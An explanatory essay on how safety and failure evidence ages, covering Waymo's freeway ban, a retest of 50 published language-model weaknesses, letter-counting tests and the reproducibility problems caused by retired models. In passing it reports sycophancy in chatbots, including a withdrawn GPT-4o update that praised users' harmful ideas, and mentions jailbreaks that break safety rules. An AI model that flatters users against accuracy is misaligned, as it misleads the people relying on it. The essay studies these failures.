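Waymo's cars have also driven into roadworks. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). On Highway 280, another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing the traffic. The DMV said the cars had kept entering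 construction zones despite corrective actions, so this was a second case in which fixes had not ended the problem.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no car hit anything. It then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

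The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction in injury crashes. A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash, and even a few injuries would barely change the reduction. Suppose Waymo's cars had wrongly entered 30 closures in their 271 million miles, and three of those entries had caused injury crashes missing from the existing count. The total would rise from 185 injury crashes to 188, and the reduction would fall from 82.0% to 81.7%.

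The average is still the right figure for deciding whether such cars should be on the road. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that it seemed sensible to allow them once they were safer than the average human driver, because waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to more deaths. But a good average is a weak justification for leaving a specific fault unfixed when the company could fix it while its cars keep running elsewhere. It can also hide a risk that falls mainly on a few people, such as road workers. California's order reflects this by restricting the cars only on freeways.

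### Evidence that the cars stop for buses

To show that it has solved the school bus problem, Waymo would need to report how often its cars have encountered a stopped school bus since the latest update and how often they passed it illegally, whether or not anyone issued a citation. More miles without a crash would not show this. About 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass illegally less than once in 10,000 encounters. An independent reviewer could compare Waymo's records with footage from the cameras on Austin's buses to find violations that the cars' own software had failed to recognise.

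The count should include cases where a remote worker made the decision, and the cause of every violation should be listed. Otherwise Waymo could fix one cause and report success while another continued to lead to violations.

Ordinary driving may also take years to produce the most awkward situations, so testers should look for them deliberately, as researchers do with adversarial images. They could have a car approach from a side street, as in Atlanta, or let other vehicles pass the bus first, as in Austin. Four hours in a car park can cover only a few of these situations. Waymo would also have to repeat the tests before each software release, because a release introduced the fault.

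Freeway closures need the same kind of record, showing how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. During the ban, passenger trips on the state's freeways can't supply that record, so the first evidence of a fix will have to come from simulations, closed tracks or roads elsewhere.

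## Fifty published weaknesses tested again

Waymo's old miles become less useful as evidence whenever the company changes its software. Published findings about language models have a similar problem, because developers replace the models every few months while people keep citing the findings for years. In November 2026, Queen and Zou published a set of 50 retests of widely cited findings, including the retest in which they found that recent models rarely invent references.

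The original findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Queen and Zou repeated each experiment on the same panel of 20 models. They expressed each result as a relative effect size, e, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has gone. For each finding, they then fitted a trend line of e against the models' release dates and classified the finding by the line's value on 30 September 2026.

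| Class | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; failing at arithmetic in bases other than ten; missing facts in the middle of a long text; giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse; inventing names of software packages; preferring longer answers when judging; giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
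| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Preferring its own writing when judging; praising what the user says they like; picking some "random" numbers far too often |

A model shows the reversal curse if it can name an actor's mother but can't name the actor when given the mother's name. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules.

Most of the expired findings concern mistakes on tasks with a right answer. One likely reason is that developers can automatically check a sum or a letter count during training but have no answer key for how much praise a poem deserves.

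Some forms of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, have improved while others have worsened. Newer models are much less likely than older ones to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but they adjust their praise more to the user's taste. A developer who announced that sycophancy was fixed would therefore need to say which kind. According to Губайловский, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it praised every idea users had, including harmful ones. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings.

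The expired half of this finding may still hold when the user pushes harder. The University of Arizona news release *Study* describes an assessment of seven models that gave in to mistaken arguments in conversation, and it warns that one-off exchanges might not reveal the problem.

### How long a finding lasts

Queen and Zou report that most of the findings no longer held or had weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Губайловский gives the average time until a finding expired as about 16 months. Excessively long reasoning about simple arithmetic disappeared fastest, after about six weeks. The tendency to stereotype Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

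The 16-month figure covers only findings that had already expired, so it doesn't show how long a typical finding lasts. Suppose someone installs ten light bulbs and checks them after 30 months. Four have failed, after 16 months on average, and six still work. The ten bulbs will last at least 24.4 months on average, even if the other six fail immediately. Similarly, 28 of the 50 findings had not expired when Queen and Zou tested them, and some were less than a year old. According to a caption in Губайловский's article, about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

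### What "expired" leaves behind

A finding expires when the error rate falls to a fifth or less of the published rate. By that standard, a finding about invented references could expire while about one in nine references was still fake.

The cut-off is relative to the original result, so an expired failure can be more common than one that persists. If one failure has fallen from 90% to 15%, e is 0.17 and the finding has expired. If another has fallen from 5% to 4%, e is 0.8, which is far from the cut-off. A user would still encounter the first failure almost four times as often as the second. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model therefore needs the current failure rate itself.

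Other findings measure a gap between two rates, which can close because the better rate got worse. One of the expired findings was that models failed to answer more often in Arabic than in English. In an invented example, a model fails to answer 30% of questions in Arabic and 10% in English, a gap of 20 points. The model's successor fails to answer 32% in Arabic and 29% in English. The gap is now 3 points and e is 0.15, so the finding has expired, but Arabic speakers get slightly fewer answers than before.

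An effect can also reverse. Earlier models preferred AI-written abstracts to human-written ones, but the trend line for this finding has since crossed zero, which indicates a preference for human-written abstracts. Queen and Zou class the finding as expired, which is correct for the original claim. But a judge that prefers human-written abstracts is also biased, and anyone using models to screen conference submissions would need to know how large the new bias is.

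The trend line combines models that behave very differently. If, among models released at about the same time, one in five still fails as often as the original and the others never fail, their average e is 0.2 and the finding counts as expired, even though a fifth of them haven't improved at all. *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026) suggests instead using a panel like Queen and Zou's to look for behaviour that every model shares, since it is less likely to be a quirk of one product.

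The 44% probably doesn't apply to published findings in general either, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited ones. Developers hear about famous failures and have a reason to fix them. Striking results also attract more citations, and some are striking partly by luck. If a small study measured a gap of 25 points when the real one was 10, a perfect retest of the same model would give an e of about 0.4, and the finding would seem to have faded though nothing had changed. This is why Queen and Zou's reproduction checks matter. The surest check is to rerun the original model, but sometimes that is no longer possible.

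Finally, Queen and Zou used the original prompts. This keeps the comparison fair, but many of those prompts have been public for years, so a newer model may have seen them in training. Passing them shows only that the failure is solved in the first of the five senses, which is that the model now handles the original examples correctly.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

The best-known of the expired failures is also the easiest to fix by memorisation. In 2024 people noticed that leading chatbots often answered "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". In March 2026, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) described counting the r's as something models couldn't do "until recently".

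A language model doesn't receive a word as a row of letters. Software first divides the text into tokens, which are common chunks of text, and replaces each one with a number. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* shows the strawberry question as GPT-4o receives it:

| How | many | R | 's | are | in | strawberry | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5299 | 1991 | 460 | 885 | 553 | 306 | 101830 | 30 |

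Nothing about the number 101830 indicates that the word contains an r, let alone three. The model can know this only from its training, for instance from texts in which somebody spells the word out. Other systems divide "strawberry" into several tokens, but the pieces are still numbers. (*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives them as "str", "raw" and "berry", which would spell a word with four r's.)

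To say immediately how many r's are in "strawberry", the model has to recall the spelling and count the r's before it writes its first word. If it first writes out the letters one by one, each becomes a separate token that it can read back, so it can keep a running total. Reasoning models often do this without being asked. Anthropic's published instructions for some earlier versions of Claude told the model to number each letter before answering, but the company dropped that instruction with Claude 4.

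Tokens are probably not the whole explanation. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that rare words caused no more errors than common ones, as they should have if the main problem were not knowing the spelling. Errors increased with the length of the word, and especially with the number of letters that appeared more than once. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tried to expose the letters in words by altering them, such as by shuffling the letters or inserting extra characters, and no alteration helped every model. Counting seems to be difficult for a model even when the letters are easier to identify.

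Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, had GPT-4o count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence after the model had learned to answer the strawberry question. GPT-4o went word by word, but by its tenth count it had gotten three counts wrong and skipped six words.

### Telling a memorised answer from a general one

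A test of whether a model can count letters should change the question so that a memorised "three" is wrong. Raspberry and cranberry are poor choices because each also has three r's.

| Question | Right answer | What a right answer helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberry" | 3 | Very little, since the answer is all over the internet |
| r's in "blackberry" | 2 | A habit of answering "three" for any berry |
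| a's in "strawberry" | 1 | A stored answer that ignores which letter the user asked about |
| r's in "strawberrry" | 4 | Reading a misspelled word as the familiar one |
| r's in "brarrendorry" | 5 | Reliance on the remembered spelling of a real word |

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes several tests of this sort from 16 November 2025. The leading models answered the original "strawberry" question correctly, but some still failed on misspelled and made-up words. Adding an extra r to "strawberry" and a confusing remark in brackets made Gemini fail. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. Its examples are selected from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they show that the failure still existed but not how common it was.

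A proper estimate needs hundreds of new questions, with the right answers spread evenly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows why the spread matters. It found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did about as well as random guessing, which would score 33%. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "one" to nearly everything, which would have earned an almost perfect score on a test made up of words with a single r.

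The paper's conclusion, published in April 2026, that language models are unreliable at counting letters is weak evidence against the verdict of "expired". All three model families it tested date from 2024, and the two models it examines most closely are small, with about three billion parameters each. The conclusion still holds for the models tested, but it may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

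Random strings are useful as new words because no model can have memorised them, but the software divides them into smaller tokens than English text, which hide fewer letters from the model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the two on several character-level tasks, with an average of 1.9 characters per token for random strings and 3.2 for English. A model that scored the same on both could be relying on memory for English and on the smaller tokens for the random strings. Comparing English words with made-up words that the software divides into equally large tokens would avoid this problem.

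For models released in 2026, the best evidence is Queen and Zou's trend, which puts letter counting among the failures that newer models mostly no longer show. Губайловский reports that one of Queen and Zou's prompts asked about "strawberry", and a right answer to that question is almost no evidence that a model can count letters. A failure can also count as expired while some errors remain. If the original models miscounted half of the words they were given, letter counting would count as expired with the trend line at 10%.

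Few people need a chatbot to count letters, and a chatbot that can run code can count them exactly. The underlying weakness matters more in tasks such as following a map drawn in text characters or reading a table laid out with spaces. *SubTokenTest*, a benchmark published in July 2026, has ten practical tasks of this kind. A model that has learned to count r's could still fail them, which is a reason to test for the general weakness and not only its most famous example.

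### Confirming a failure and retiring it

Queen and Zou's cut-off depends on how much of an effect remains. Pu, Zhao and Yin (2026), in *PAPER2LLM++*, instead use a rule that depends on whether a test can detect any effect. Their system reads papers about language models' failures and trains a model to overcome them. Before training, it checks whether the model has each failure.

The system repeats the paper's own comparison on 30% of the paper's benchmark. For GSM-Symbolic, which is among the 30 papers they used, this means comparing original mathematics problems with altered ones. The drop is

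Δ = score on the original questions − score on the altered questions.

To see how much the drop, Δ, depends on the choice of questions, the system draws a new set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates Δ. It does this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It confirms the failure only if that whole range is above zero.

The two rules can conflict in both directions. Suppose the original paper reported a drop of 20 points, so the finding expires at 4 points or less. The ranges in this invented example are calculated by treating the two sets of questions as separate samples.

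| Drop in the new model | Questions in each set | 95% range | Pu and colleagues' rule | One-fifth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (95% to 92%) | 200 | −1.8 to 7.8 | Not confirmed | Expired |
| 3 points (95% to 92%) | 6,000 | 2.1 to 3.9 | Confirmed | Expired |
| 8 points (90% to 82%) | 100 | −1.6 to 17.6 | Not confirmed | Not expired |

In the second row, the failure is small but real. In the last row, the model may well have lost a large part of its accuracy, but 100 questions are too few to be sure. Pu and colleagues' rule requires strong evidence to confirm a failure, which makes it more likely to miss real ones. This does little harm in their system, where the only consequence is that the model misses some training. But a failure that is "not confirmed" may still exist, so the result doesn't show that it has been fixed.

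A finding can be retired if the upper end of its range is below the largest tolerable drop, because the failure is then small enough even on a pessimistic reading. With a tolerance of 4 points, only the second row passes. It is also the only row where the failure is confirmed, so a failure can be real and still too small to matter. If the range includes both zero and an intolerable drop, the test was too small to settle the question.

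A fixed failure can also return. Each time Pu and colleagues' system trains a model to overcome a failure, it sets aside up to 50 test examples and reruns them after every later round of training. This is a sensible precaution against large relapses, but by the zero-failure bound, 50 answers without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Pu and colleagues tested their system on two small models from 2024, so their results don't show how many of the 30 failures the best current models still have.

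Neither rule shows whether a model has improved or something around it is catching its mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested this. He keeps his job applications, language study and other paperwork in a collection of files that AI agents edit every day. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, he added either a written rule for the agents to read or a program that checked their work. Some weeks later he chose five past mistakes and restored the files to their state just before each fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each original task three times without the fix and three times with it.

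Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, it didn't make the mistake even without the fix. In the fourth, it didn't update some totals in the documentation after adding a new item, as an agent had also failed to do before. The fix, an automatic check, caught this every time, so it was still needed. A written rule had less effect on an older model, Sonnet 4.5, which greatly overestimated how long simple jobs would take with or without the rule.

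The results are only suggestive because each condition was run three times, and three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. But the comparison is a good one, and companies could run it on a larger scale. A chatbot may avoid a certain mistake only because of a line in its instructions or a filter that checks its replies. In that case, people who use the same model without that safeguard will still encounter the failure. If the model no longer needs the safeguard, the company can remove it, as Anthropic did with its advice on counting letters.

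### Models that nobody can test again

Models can only be retested while they are still available. The study of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents could include Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic still offered it. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions a study led by a Brown University researcher that used Claude 3 Haiku, among other models, and found that AI therapy could breach ethical standards. Wheeler's *LLMs for Mortals 6 months later* (2026) describes rerunning all the code in a programming book half a year after its release. Claude 3 Haiku was one of three models that no longer responded. The book had used it to compare an old, cheap model with a newer one, so Wheeler had to substitute a different comparison.

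Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight models identified the rules and conditions in a prompt. Within ten weeks, the service he used had withdrawn four of them. A ninth model, DeepSeek V3.1, had failed in all 27 of its logged attempts. Sarkar first blamed the model or its service, but later suspected that his own software had stopped waiting for responses too soon. By then the service had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 too, so he could not check.

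All of Sarkar's models had published weights, which anyone with enough computing power can download, keep and test again later. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, warns that the results still depend on the hardware and software used to run the model. Vilhuber considers exact reproduction generally impossible for models available only through a company's interface, partly because the company may update a model without saying so.

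Slow publication makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* examined 732 comparisons of language models published in 2026 and found that 69% tested models that were already at least a year old. Turner cites a paper from April 2026 which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain exam questions, but which tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The students' advantage may have shrunk or disappeared by the time the paper was published.

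Some studies don't identify their models precisely enough for a retest. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 studies and other records, including a December 2025 study of how AI models did on Persian medical exams. That study was fairly up to date but didn't say which versions of GPT-5 and the other models it had used. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the exact version and the date of each test, and by publishing every reply as well as the scores. Others can then regrade the old replies even if they can't get new ones.

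A model that is still on sale may also have changed. Yang and Wang suspected this of Opus 5 when it began to reject far fewer impossible engineering problems. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, describes a way to watch for such changes. The project first asked Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 questions four times. The model was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them, so those questions would probably not reveal a slight change in its ability. The project kept 78 of the questions that Opus 5.5 sometimes missed and has asked them every day since September 2026.

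Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% on these questions in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change reached the threshold the project had set in advance for declaring a difference. Because of the margin of error, the comparison could reliably detect only a change of several points. But these questions are so sensitive that a fall of four points is equivalent to losing about three of the original 2,336, so a large decline in the skills they cover would have been hard to miss.
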